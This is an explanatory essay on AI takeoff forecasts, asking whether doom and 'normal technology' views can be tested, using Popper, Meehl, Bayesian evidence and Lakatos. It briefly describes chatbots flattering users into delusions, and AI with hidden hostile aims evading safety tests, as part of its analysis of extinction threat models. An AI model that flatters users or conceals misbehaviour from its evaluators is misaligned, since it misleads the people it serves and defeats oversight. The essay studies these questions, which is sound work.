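# Can rival views of AI risk be tested, and what do their proponents do when predictions fail?

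## The rival views of how AI will develop

People who study where artificial intelligence (AI) is heading disagree sharply about the long run. Some expect AI to become so capable, so quickly, that it kills everyone. Others expect its effects to be large but to arrive over decades, as electricity's did, while firms and governments work out how to use it. The argument goes back at least to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it on a blog. People on every side have since made forecasts, and some of those can now be checked.

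### The vocabulary

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for testing AI systems. Researchers call it "saturated" when AI systems match or beat human experts across all of it. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do, rates software tasks by how long they take a human expert. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task that it completes about half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave a horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second estimate is rough (its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours) because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the newer model.

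Strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do at a computer, including learning new tasks. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a November 2025 Asterisk essay co-written by members of two opposing camps, uses the phrase "humans in the cloud" for this idea. A company with strong AGI could move a system from bookkeeping to chip design and expect it to learn the new job, as a gifted remote employee would.

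Superintelligence is a more distant prospect. In *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, the journalist Sigal Samuel (2025) describes it as AI smarter than any human and smarter than humanity collectively. Chess programs already beat every human player, and a superintelligence would have that kind of lead in science, strategy and persuasion too.

Alignment is the problem of training AI to behave in line with people's values and expectations. Samuel gives flattery as an example of a failure. Some chatbots have agreed with their users so readily that the users came to believe they were messiahs or had discovered a new kind of mathematics. Nobody trained the chatbots to do this, and the companies' attempts to reduce the flattery did not end it.

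Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces better AI, which may make progress increasingly fast. A partial version already exists. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They calculate that AI alone accounts for a speed-up of about 1.7 times, so that a year's work now covers what once took 1.7 years. METR's range for the total speed-up was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times. Whether progress will keep accelerating in this way or stall is one of the main points in dispute.

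Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Takeoff* distinguishes this from "timelines", meaning how long until advanced AI arrives, because two people can agree on the arrival date and disagree completely about what follows. The blogger Scott Alexander describes one takeoff forecast, by the researcher Tom Davidson, in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson expects about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. He expects significantly superhuman AI within another year.

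### Six positions

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, state their view in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The claim applies to a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques", a phrase from the book quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site. They argue that companies grow today's models from huge quantities of text and that nobody understands how the resulting numbers produce behaviour, so nobody can choose what a superintelligence would want. *More Was Possible*, a review of the book in Asterisk, sums up the next step of the argument: whatever the superintelligence wanted, keeping humans alive would not be the most efficient way to get it. Yudkowsky has put the odds of disaster at 99.5%, and Soares told Samuel "above 95 percent". Neither thinks the problem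 is insoluble in principle, and Yudkowsky hopes that an aligned superintelligence will one day settle other solar systems. They want everyone to stop building until somebody knows how to do it safely.

Hanson compared the coming of AI to the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, in which many people improved many technologies over decades or centuries, building on each other's inventions. "Industrialization" did not happen at any single moment. Alexander describes this comparison in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He followed the 2008 debate as a reader and later co-wrote one of the scenarios that Hanson's intellectual successors dispute. Hanson also expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains, meaning software copies of particular people. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain uploading, but his economic argument does not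 depend on uploads, and others have taken it up.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, is the most prominent proponent of a slow takeoff. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build slightly worse AGI first, and that this weaker AI would already transform the world. He therefore expects the world economy to double over a four-year period before it first doubles over a one-year period. The economy now takes about 25 years to double, so even this "slow" takeoff would be the fastest growth in history. He gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

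*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) presents a forecast as a story about an invented company, OpenBrain, which concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2026 in the story, OpenBrain is improving its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI. During 2027 its systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027 because it was then their single most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They have since moved those estimates both earlier and later. As of November 2026, Lifland and colleagues think an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

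Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published the main opposing statement, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), in the same month as *AI 2027*. They class AI with electricity and the internet, which they also count as "normal" despite their large effects. Researchers invent methods, firms turn those methods into products, and people and organisations then adopt the products. Each stage can only move so fast, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic effects to take decades. They believe people can stay in control of AI without any technical breakthrough, and they regard superintelligence, as others usually describe it, as an incoherent idea. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan put more weight on how much AI will change the world. They describe AI as transformative and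 call for serious institutional reform, but still expect human and organisational change to set the pace.

A looser group doubts that current methods will lead to AGI. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reports a March 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey predates the models of 2026, and its question leaves open whether some other method would succeed. Doubters point to diminishing returns from hardware and a limited supply of good training data. François Chollet, who created a well-known set of reasoning puzzles for AI called ARC-AGI, argued in 2024 that the industry's devotion to large language models, the technology behind chatbots, had set AGI back by five to ten years. Someone who doubts current methods can still expect sudden change. In a 2021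 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that the first transformative AI would not be a bigger GPT-3 (then OpenAI's leading language model) and would come when somebody discovered how to make machines truly intelligent. He expected the change to be sudden for that reason.

### Why the disagreement is hard to break up

Samuel trained in philosophy and is used to comparing an argument with its counterargument and judging which is stronger, but she found she couldn't do this with AI. She compares the experience to seeing the drawing that looks like a rabbit and then like a duck, but never like both at once, and concludes that the rivals are offering whole worldviews. A worldview, she says, contains foundational assumptions, evidence and methods for interpreting it, ways of making predictions, and values. These parts interlock, so the whole can look sound even when one part is faulty. Narayanan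 and Kapoor likewise say in their essay that they are "stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition".

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to go through a similar cycle of practice and improvement. Mistakes on a road can kill people, so developers could widen each round of testing only a little. They infer that progress will be similarly limited wherever mistakes have serious consequences. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo's group replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay reflects how inefficiently past AI learned from data. They see no reason why future AI should share this weakness. The two groups agree on the facts about cars but differ over which comparison matters,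 and each group's choice comes from its other beliefs.

The two views overlap more than the rabbit-duck comparison suggests, though. Three *AI 2027* authors wrote the joint Asterisk essay with Narayanan, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini, and they found eleven points on which they all agree. Among these are that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it came within a decade, and that alignment remains unsolved.

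### Speed, smoothness and danger

People in this debate often talk as if "fast", "sudden" and "dangerous" went together. They are answers to separate questions.

Speed is a matter of calendar time, while smoothness is a matter of whether progress keeps to its earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a departure from the trend by how many years of progress at the past rate would equal a single advance. If the best score on some test has risen by two points a year and a new system adds twenty, that is a jump of ten years. Progress can be very fast without any such jump. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes a curve that keeps getting steeper, which is enough for very fast progress, from a discontinuity, which requires a switch to a new kind of growth. Alexander compares fast but continuous progress to Mount Everest,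 whose face is continuous at every point but which nobody would want to ski down. Kokotajlo's group has repeated the comparison and insists that its own model of an intelligence explosion contains no discontinuities.

The same progress can look smooth on one measure and abrupt on another. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it rises from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about improved benchmark scores, but when it rises from 66 to 200, society becomes unrecognisable within the year. The growth rate is the same throughout, but only someone who already knew which quantity to plot could have seen that.

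How dangerous AI will be is a separate question. A gradual takeoff gives people time to test weaker systems and involve governments, but it also spreads decisions over so many companies and states that nobody may be able to steer AI's development. A sudden takeoff gives little warning and leaves most of the control with whoever gets there first. Astral Codex Ten describes these consequences, which affect what preparations make sense more than whether things end well. Views about whether people can control AI matter at least as much as views about takeoff speed. All the joint essay's signatories expect AI systems to remain misaligned, often in ways that tests miss. Narayanan and Kapoor think other safeguards can manage much of the problem, while Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect those safeguards to fail once AI is far more capable than people.

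So a person can be right about one question and wrong about another. Suppose AI takes over AI research in 2028, improves quickly but without sudden jumps, and does what its operators ask. Kokotajlo's group would have been right about speed and Christiano about smoothness, while Yudkowsky and Soares would have been wrong about danger. Or suppose strong AGI takes until 2075, and superintelligence follows and kills everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor would have judged the pace well, and Yudkowsky and Soares would have been right about danger, since their central claim includes no date.

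### The complaint each side makes

Each side suspects the others of being able to explain away any outcome. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this charge against Yudkowsky and Soares in the title of their paper, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Yudkowsky makes a similar charge against Christiano, arguing that someone free to choose the graph can always make progress look gradual in retrospect. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor announce a worldview and then defend its propositions without addressing the counterarguments. Narayanan and Kapoor have said that their case for slow impact would hold even if progress in AI methods sped up without limit, so a startling new model does not by itself count against their view.

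Yet both of these last two camps have said something about how their views could be proved wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed, or stopped being useful, if strong AGI is in use within a decade, and that recursive self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027* in such detail partly so that readers could judge it years later.

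Rival worldviews are hard to test in practice because they can predict much the same near future. In July 2025 members of both camps spent a two-day workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none. In their joint essay, they all expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and agreed that AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably even at the end of that year. The overlap has since shrunk. By November 2026 the forecasters in Kokotajlo's group gave chances ranging from 35% to 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

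These forecasts differ so much that evidence from the next year or two could favor one camp over another, which evidence from 2025 could not do. Whether it does depends on which of the camps' claims could realistically be proved wrong, and on how their proponents respond when one fails.

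## What makes a prediction a test

People who call a view of AI "unfalsifiable" may mean different things. A claim is falsifiable in principle if some conceivable observation would contradict it. It is checkable in practice if someone can make that observation with available means, and early enough to use the answer. A risky prediction is one that would probably fail if the view behind it were false. None of these properties determines whether a claim is true.

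The claim that Julius Caesar died with an even number of hairs on his head is falsifiable in principle, because somebody could have counted them at the time, but nobody can check it now. The prediction that AI companies will release new models next year will be easy to check, but it is not risky, because people in every camp expect it. A claim can also be true but impossible to check. In about 100 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have carried distant galaxies out of sight. An astronomer living then who guessed that billions of them exist would be right but would have no way to show it.

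A prediction tests one view against another if the two views give it different probabilities and people can find out in time whether it came true. The more the probabilities differ, the stronger the test. Even the most famous test in the philosophy of science depended on what the rival theories predicted, though people usually talk about testing a single theory.

### Popper and the eclipse

In 1919, the philosopher Karl Popper was a student in Vienna, where many of his friends admired Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler. In *Science* (1962), the text of a 1953 lecture, Popper recalled his unease that these friends saw their theories confirmed everywhere they looked. He once told Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's ideas. Adler had never seen the child, but he immediately explained the case in terms of inferiority feelings. When Popper asked how he could be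 so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler presumably now counted this case as part of that experience.

Popper illustrated the problem with two invented cases. One man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another gives his life trying to save a child. Adler could say that both men felt inferior, and that the first needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. A Freudian could explain the first man's behaviour by repression and the second's by sublimation. Popper couldn't think of any behaviour that either theory would fail to explain, and he concluded that such explanations gave the theories very little support.

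Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, had just faced a test it could have failed. It implied that the sun bends passing starlight, so stars that appear close to the sun should look slightly shifted away from it. Astronomers could photograph such stars only during a total eclipse, then compare the picture with one of the same stars taken at night. Arthur Eddington's expedition did this in 1919 and found the shift. Popper thought that if the stars had not shifted, as everybody before Einstein would have expected, the theory would have been refuted.

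The size of the shift mattered too. *Heads I win, tails you lose* (2015), a blog post about severe tests, gives Einstein's figure as 1.75 arcseconds for light that just grazes the sun (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Popper admitted in a footnote that classical physics could account for about half of this, if light consists of particles that gravity attracts. So the astronomers had to choose between no shift, a shift of roughly 0.9 arcseconds and a shift of 1.75. A blurry photograph that showed only that the stars had moved would have ruled out the first possibility, but it would not have distinguished the classical prediction from Einstein's.

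Popper distinguished testability from truth. Few people in his circle believed in 1919 that Einstein was right, and he thought that Freud and Adler had noticed important things. He also thought that a view could become less testable over time. By his account, Marx's early predictions about the coming revolution were testable and failed, and Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. Scientists also revise their assumptions after a failed prediction, and sometimes they are right to. To guard against evasion, Popper wanted people to agree beforehand which observations would refute a theory. Astrologers avoid refutation by making predictions so vague that they can hardly fail.

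### Meehl's weather forecasts

Popper noted that some tests are riskier than others. In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, the psychologist Paul Meehl (1978) illustrated this with an imaginary theory of climate. If the theory predicted rain at some point next April and rain fell, nobody would be impressed. Nor would they be impressed if it correctly predicted more rain in April than in May, however strong the statistics. If it correctly predicted rain on exactly seven of the thirty days, people might pay some attention but would suspect luck. They would start to take the theory seriously if it correctly named the seven days, and even more so if it also gave the inches of rain for each day.

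There are about two million ways to choose seven days out of thirty, so someone who knew only that April would have seven wet days would have about one chance in two million of naming them all. *Appraising and Amending Theories* (ohexel, 2025) quotes a later paper in which Meehl states the general principle that a theory earns credit by predicting what would otherwise be a "damn strange coincidence".

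Near misses can earn credit too. A forecaster who names seven days and gets six right has, strictly speaking, made a failed prediction, but someone guessing would get at least six right only about once in 12,600 tries. Recording only the failure discards most of the information.

Meehl criticized his own field, psychology, because researchers often treated a theory as supported if two groups differed at all in the expected direction. Any two groups nearly always differ a little, so these predictions were barely riskier than predicting rain in April. Forecasts that AI "will keep improving" or "will still make mistakes" are similarly unlikely to be wrong.

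### Putting numbers on evidence

Downey, in *Absence of Evidence*, defines evidence by comparing two hypotheses. An observation favours a hypothesis if it would be more likely under that hypothesis than under the alternative. The likelihood ratio measures by how much: it is the probability that one view gave to what happened, divided by the probability that its rival gave. Bayes' rule then tells people how far to shift their odds:

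odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening this year under view A and a 30% chance under view B. If it happens, the odds shift towards A by a factor of 3 (90/30). If it doesn't, which had a 10% chance under A and a 70% chance under B, the odds shift towards B by a factor of 7. The table shows the result for somebody who initially thought the views equally likely.

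| Outcome | Chance under A | Chance under B | Shift in the odds | Probability of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 90% | 30% | 3 to 1 towards A | 75% |
| The event does not happen | 10% | 70% | 7 to 1 towards B | 12.5% |

Evidence is often easier to count in bits. One bit is a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1, and each further bit doubles the ratio. A ratio of 3 to 1 is about 1.6 bits, and 7 to 1 is about 2.8. Meehl's seven named days would provide about 21 bits of evidence against a rival who was only guessing.

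Bits are convenient because they add up across tests. If A is correct, an event like the one in the table will usually favor A but sometimes favor B, with an average gain for A of about 1.1 bits. Someone who starts out thinking B is a thousand times as likely as A is about ten bits away from even odds, and would need around nine such events to get there. The events would have to be independent. If scores on nine benchmarks rise together because one company released a better model, they are closer to one test than nine.

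Now suppose that A and B both give the event an 80% chance. The ratio is 80 to 80 if it happens and 20 to 20 if it doesn't, so neither outcome changes the odds between them. This was roughly the situation in mid-2025, when members of the rival AI camps met and found that they expected much the same from the next few years. A surprise could have been evidence against both camps and in favor of someone who had predicted it, but it could not have shown which camp was right.

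To run a test, rivals have to find an event they disagree about, as Christiano and Yudkowsky did when they bet on AI and the Mathematical Olympiad. They also have to state probabilities, because saying only that something "could" happen gives no number to put into the ratio.

### Counting both outcomes as support

In 1631 Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches, described how their accusers reasoned. They took a woman's wicked life as proof of guilt, but they took a good life as proof too, because they believed witches try to appear virtuous. They also treated both fear and calm in prison as proof that she was guilty.

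Yudkowsky retells this story in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* and explains what is wrong with the reasoning. If an event would raise your confidence in a view, its absence must lower it. More exactly, take the confidence you would have after each possible outcome and weight it by how likely you think that outcome is. The average must equal the confidence you have now:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

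Here H is the view, E is the event, and P(H | E) is the probability of H once E has happened. The rule implies that nobody can design a test that they should expect, on average, to strengthen their belief. The numbers in the table fit the rule. A person who thinks A and B equally likely should give the event a 60% chance, halfway between A's 90% and B's 30%. That person has a 60% chance of moving to 75% confidence in A and a 40% chance of moving to 12.5%, which averages to the 50% they started with.

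The two shifts need not be the same size, because an outcome moves you more the less you expected it. Someone who is already confident becomes barely more confident after a success but much less confident after a failure. How much an absence counts also depends on how hard people have looked. Downey gives the example of unicorns. People have explored most of the world's land without finding one, which is good evidence that there are none. Not finding one during an afternoon in a small wood would be very weak evidence.

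Someone reasons as Spee's accusers did if they say that a chatbot's bad behaviour shows that AI is hostile and that its good behaviour shows that it has learned to hide its hostility. A sceptic reasons the same way if they treat a slow year as proof that AI has stalled and a fast year as the last spurt before it stalls.

A more careful person might say only that good behaviour is weak evidence of harmlessness, which can be consistent with treating misbehaviour as stronger evidence of hostility. Suppose a round of tests has a 10% chance of catching misbehaviour in an AI with hidden hostile aims, and a 5% chance with a harmless one. Catching misbehaviour doubles the odds that the AI is hostile. A clean round lowers those odds by a factor of 95/90, or about 1.06, so thirteen independent clean rounds would roughly cancel out one that caught misbehaviour.

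Spee heard so many confessions that he saw every branch of the accusers' argument. Someone who attended a single trial would have heard only one branch, which might have sounded reasonable. Yudkowsky says this is why scientists write down their predictions in advance. They also need to write down what they will conclude if the opposite happens.

### From "unfalsifiable" to "wrong"

Yudkowsky and Soares have a theory about why training produces AI with the wrong aims. If that theory makes predictions only about future superintelligence and none about earlier systems, Barnett and colleagues argue, then it is "functionally unfalsifiable". They accept that it would be unreasonable to demand an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. Their complaint is that the theory lacks support from the AI that people already have. It is easy to slide from a complaint like this to the conclusion that the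 view must be wrong. Spelled out, that argument runs:

1. Before any catastrophe, the view predicts nothing that its rivals do not also predict.
2. So nothing that anyone has observed can favour the view over its rivals.
3. If no observation favours a view, people should reject it.
4. So people should reject this view.

Whether the view makes distinctive predictions is a question of fact, and the answer depends on which rivals it is compared with. If it makes none, Bayes' rule does imply that observations cannot favour it. But the third step is wrong to treat this as a reason to lower the view's odds, because an outcome to which rivals give the same probability leaves the odds unchanged. And if nobody can test the claim that AI will kill everyone, nobody can test the claim that it won't. A rule of rejecting untested views would require people to reject both claims, although one of them must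 be true.

Someone might object that a claim can be harder to refute than its denial. No number of quiet years would refute "this volcano will erupt one day", because the claim sets no date, but a single eruption would refute "this volcano will never erupt". Only the denial is falsifiable in Popper's strict sense.

Probabilities make the difference less stark. If one person gives the volcano a 2% chance of erupting each year and another gives it no chance, then fifty years without an eruption shift the odds by a factor of about 2.7 towards the second person. A forecaster who refuses to give even a rough rate can't be tested this way, and people can fairly criticize them for that.

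The philosopher John Norton argues more generally, in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, that evidence supports claims in complicated ways, so a test as simple as falsifiability is unlikely to separate good proposals from bad. People use it, he says, because it seems to offer a quick way to do so.

Suppose an engineer correctly calculates that the dam above a village will burst the first time the lake behind it fills up, which has never happened. Until then, a sound dam and an unsound one look the same from the village, so the villagers can check her forecast directly only when it is too late. If they follow the rule and reject whatever they can't test, they will stay and drown.

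The engineer's forecast can deserve belief before anyone tests it, because the claims it rests on have passed tests. People can already measure the strength of the concrete and the depth of the foundations, and engineers have tried out the same equations on other dams. If she had taken no measurements and only had a strong feeling about dams, the villagers would have much less reason to believe her, though they might still want to lower the water while somebody examined the concrete.

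### The burning room

People on LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about AI takes place, have discussed the same problem using a picture of a dog in a burning room. Suppose three people are watching. Ana says the fire will spread and kill the dog. Ben says the fire will die down. Cleo says the fire will spread but the dog will somehow survive.

A minute later the room is hotter. If Ana and Cleo each gave this a 95% chance and Ben gave it 10%, the odds of Ana's view against Ben's rise by a factor of 9.5, while the odds between Ana's and Cleo's stay the same. Ana's view can therefore be tested against Ben's now, but not against Cleo's until the dog dies or gets out. If Cleo objects before then that Ana's forecast is unfalsifiable, the objection applies equally to her own when the two are compared.

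People who said years ago that powerful AI was coming soon and would be deadly risked being proved wrong on timing by everyone who thought it was centuries away. Progress since then strongly supports their view over that one, but not over the view of people who also expected powerful AI and thought it would be safe. If Ben sees the flames and decides that he now agrees with Cleo, he is entitled to change his mind, but he can't claim credit for predicting the heat.

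Critics of the example point out that everyone already knows what fire does to dogs. Without that knowledge, Ana would look more like one of the many prophets who have announced the end of the world. People who sold their possessions because they believed such a prophet came to regret it. An astronomer who predicted that an asteroid would hit the Earth could at least tell people where in the sky to look for it beforehand.

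This criticism is fair. The picture shows that a correct forecast of doom can be untestable against one rival, but it gives no reason to think that AI resembles a fire. Showing that it does requires evidence about AI, just as the engineer needed evidence about concrete.

### Untestable and nearly certain

The complaint about unfalsifiability is most serious when someone is nearly certain. Yudkowsky's 99.5% chance of disaster means odds of 199 to 1. To become that confident, a person needs about 7.6 bits of evidence if they start at even odds and about 14 if they start at 1%. If the view makes all the same near-term predictions as its rivals, that evidence can't have come from watching AI develop, so it would have to come from an argument whose premises people have tested elsewhere. Even if each of an argument's five independent steps is 95% certain, the chance that all five hold is only about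 77%.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts today's estimates of AI doom with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant. In 1662 Graunt used parish death records to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone who doubted him could go to the same records and redo the sums. Estimates of AI doom can't be checked this way, because nobody has records of other civilisations that built superintelligence.

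A person who is 99.5% sure that AI will be safe has the same difficulty. They can point to the many technologies that did not kill everyone, but they have to show that superintelligence belongs among them. Someone who puts the risk at 10% because nobody knows much is claiming far less, and they choose a middling number partly because the question is hard to test.

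## How research programmes progress or degenerate

When a prediction fails, at least one of the claims behind it must be false, but the failure does not show which one. Newton's laws of motion and gravity are not enough to predict where Mars will be tonight. An astronomer also needs the masses and current positions of the sun and planets, and has to assume that nothing else is pulling on Mars and that the telescope works. If Mars turns up in the wrong place, the error could be in the laws, the data or either assumption.

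Getting a prediction out of a theory nearly always requires extra claims, called auxiliary assumptions, so a person determined to keep the theory can nearly always blame one of them when the prediction fails. The French physicist Pierre Duhem explained this difficulty in 1906, some thirty years before Popper published his theory of falsification, as the philosopher Worrall points out. W. V. Quine later made a more sweeping version of the argument, so philosophers call it the Duhem–Quine problem.

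When a prediction fails, it is still more reasonable to blame some assumptions than others. In *Duhem's problem revisited*, Dietrich and Honenberger (2020) distinguish the purely logical problem from the one scientists usually face, in which they know more about some assumptions than others. For example, if an observation conflicts with Newton's theory and the astronomer dropped the telescope last week, the astronomer should check the telescope before doubting the theory.

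### The core and the belt

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher in Popper's department at the London School of Economics, gave the best-known account of when such excuses are legitimate. In *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, Lakatos (1978) imagines a small planet that strays from its calculated path. A Newtonian physicist suggests that an unseen planet is pulling it off course. Astronomers spend three years building a telescope big enough to see the unseen planet, and find nothing. The physicist then suggests that a cloud of dust is hiding it. A satellite finds no dust, so he suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. He never considers that Newton's theory might be wrong, although scientists would have hailed the discovery of the planet, the dust or the field as a triumph for it.

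Lakatos thought that good scientists often keep a theory even when observers fail to find something it predicts. If the Earth goes round the sun, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year. Nobody detected this shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus published his theory, but astronomers had accepted the theory long before then. Popper asked people to say in advance which observations would refute their theories. Lakatos thought this request would have baffled some Newtonians as much as some Marxists.

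Lakatos judged a whole series of theories together, which he called a research programme. The theories share a "hard core" of claims that the programme's proponents will not give up. Around the core is a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions, which proponents revise when a prediction fails. A good programme also guides these revisions. For example, when a planet strays from its predicted orbit, a Newtonian knows to look for another body whose gravity is pulling on it.

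A programme is progressive if its revisions predict new facts and some of those predictions come true. It degenerates if the revisions predict nothing new, or if their predictions keep failing. Lakatos also expected each new version to keep whatever its predecessor got right, so a programme can't progress just by withdrawing the claims that failed. Finding more examples of what everyone already expects doesn't count as progress either.

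Lakatos's favourite example of success was Halley's comet. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that a comet last seen in 1682 would return around 1758, and it did. (Lakatos greatly exaggerated when he wrote that Halley had calculated the return to the minute.) His favourite example of failure was Marxism, which predicted that workers would grow poorer, that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society, and that socialist countries would have no conflicts of interest with each other. Marxists explained each failed prediction, but in Lakatos's view their explanations only accounted for what had already happened.

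### Neptune and Vulcan

In the early nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from its calculated orbit. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and worked out where that planet had to be. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle, in Berlin, pointed a telescope at the position Le Verrier had given him and found Neptune within one degree of it.

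Thirteen years later, Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. The point in Mercury's orbit closest to the sun moves slowly round the sun, and it was moving about 38 arcseconds per century faster than the known planets could explain (the modern figure is 43). He again proposed unseen matter, either a planet or a group of small bodies inside Mercury's orbit. Astronomers named the planet Vulcan and looked for it for decades. Several people reported seeing it, but nobody could confirm the sightings. In 1915 Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity gave the right figure without any extra planet.

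Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet both times, and he had better reason to do so in 1859 because the same approach had already led to Neptune. His Vulcan proposal predicted where astronomers would find the planet, so it wasn't an ad hoc repair, meaning one that removes a failed prediction without making a new one. Anyone judging the two proposals when they were new would have had to approve of both. Only the searches showed that Neptune existed and Vulcan didn't. Later repairs made less risky predictions. In 1906 Hugo von Seeliger attributed the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit to thin matter around the sun, and chose the matter's density and position to fit the discrepancy.

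### When is a fact new?

Mercury's orbit was also a problem for Lakatos's definition of a new fact. He first required that the fact be unknown and that no rival programme predict it. Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for over half a century when Einstein explained it, so under this rule Einstein deserved no credit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes how Lakatos accepted an amendment from his colleague Elie Zahar, under which a known fact also counts as new if no rival predicts it and the programme's core wasn't designed to explain it.

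Whether a theory came before or after the evidence for it matters because the order is often a clue to how somebody built the theory. John Maynard Keynes was right that the order itself doesn't change how much the evidence supports the theory. But a theorist who adjusts a theory until it fits a known number would have produced a fit whatever the number was, so the fit is weak evidence. Einstein's fit was stronger evidence than Seeliger's because Einstein's equations contained nothing he could adjust to get 43 arcseconds, while Seeliger could adjust his cloud of matter.

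Zahar's rule can still be hard to apply. Einstein knew about Mercury all along, and in 1913 he tested an earlier version of his theory on it and got only 18 arcseconds. If that failure helped persuade him to drop the earlier version, he used Mercury to some extent in building the later one. By the same rule, the fact that Lakatos's standard puts Soviet Marxism outside science is little evidence in its favour, because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted a standard that would do so.

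A forecast published before the event avoids this dispute, because it counts as new under both definitions. People who explain an event only afterwards need to show that their view could not have explained the opposite outcome just as easily.

### What a rescue costs

Lakatos's standard can be used to judge whether a programme is progressing or degenerating, but not how confident anyone should be in its core. As Mayo (1996) notes in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, Lakatos conceded that people can defend any core "progressively", and some Bayesians think probability theory answers the questions he left open. They rely on a calculation by Jon Dorling.

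Suppose a scientist is 90% sure of a core theory and 60% sure of an auxiliary assumption, and that the two are independent. Together they rule out an event that then happens. The event was equally likely under every other combination of the two being true or false, so a rival theory explains it as well as the core theory does without the assumption.

| Combination | Probability before | Probability after |
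|---|---|---|
| Core true, assumption true | 54% | 0% |
| Core true, assumption false | 36% | 78% |
| Core false, assumption true | 6% | 13% |
| Core false, assumption false | 4% | 9% |

The event eliminates the first row. The other rows add up to 46%, so the scientist divides each by 0.46 to make them total 100% again. Confidence in the core falls from 90% to about 78%, while confidence in the assumption falls from 60% to about 13%. A scientist who keeps the core and blames the assumption is following the evidence. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, gives the general rule for this kind of case:

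odds on the core afterwards = odds beforehand × probability that the assumption was false

Here the odds fall from 9 to 1 to 3.6 to 1, because 9 × 0.4 = 3.6.

By the same rule, the odds on the core fall each time a prediction fails and the scientist blames a new, independent assumption. The table shows this for a core that starts at 90% probability, first with assumptions the scientist was 60% sure of and then with assumptions the scientist was 90% sure of.

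| Failed predictions | Core, if each assumption was 60% likely | Core, if each assumption was 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 78% | 47% |
| 2 | 59% | 8% |
| 3 | 37% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 19% | 0.1% |

Blaming a failed prediction on an assumption leaves the core view's credibility mostly intact only if the assumption was doubtful to begin with. People who were sure of the assumption when they made the forecast can't limit the damage by deciding afterwards that it had always been shaky. They could have admitted the doubt at the start, but then a success would have supported the core view less, because the core view would have implied a weaker prediction.

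Successes can offset failures. In the 60% column, each failure divides the core's odds by 2.5, so five failures divide them by about 98. A single new prediction that comes true roughly cancels all five if it was a hundred times more likely with the core right than with the core wrong. This is why the successful prediction of Neptune could outweigh many unsolved problems in Newtonian astronomy.

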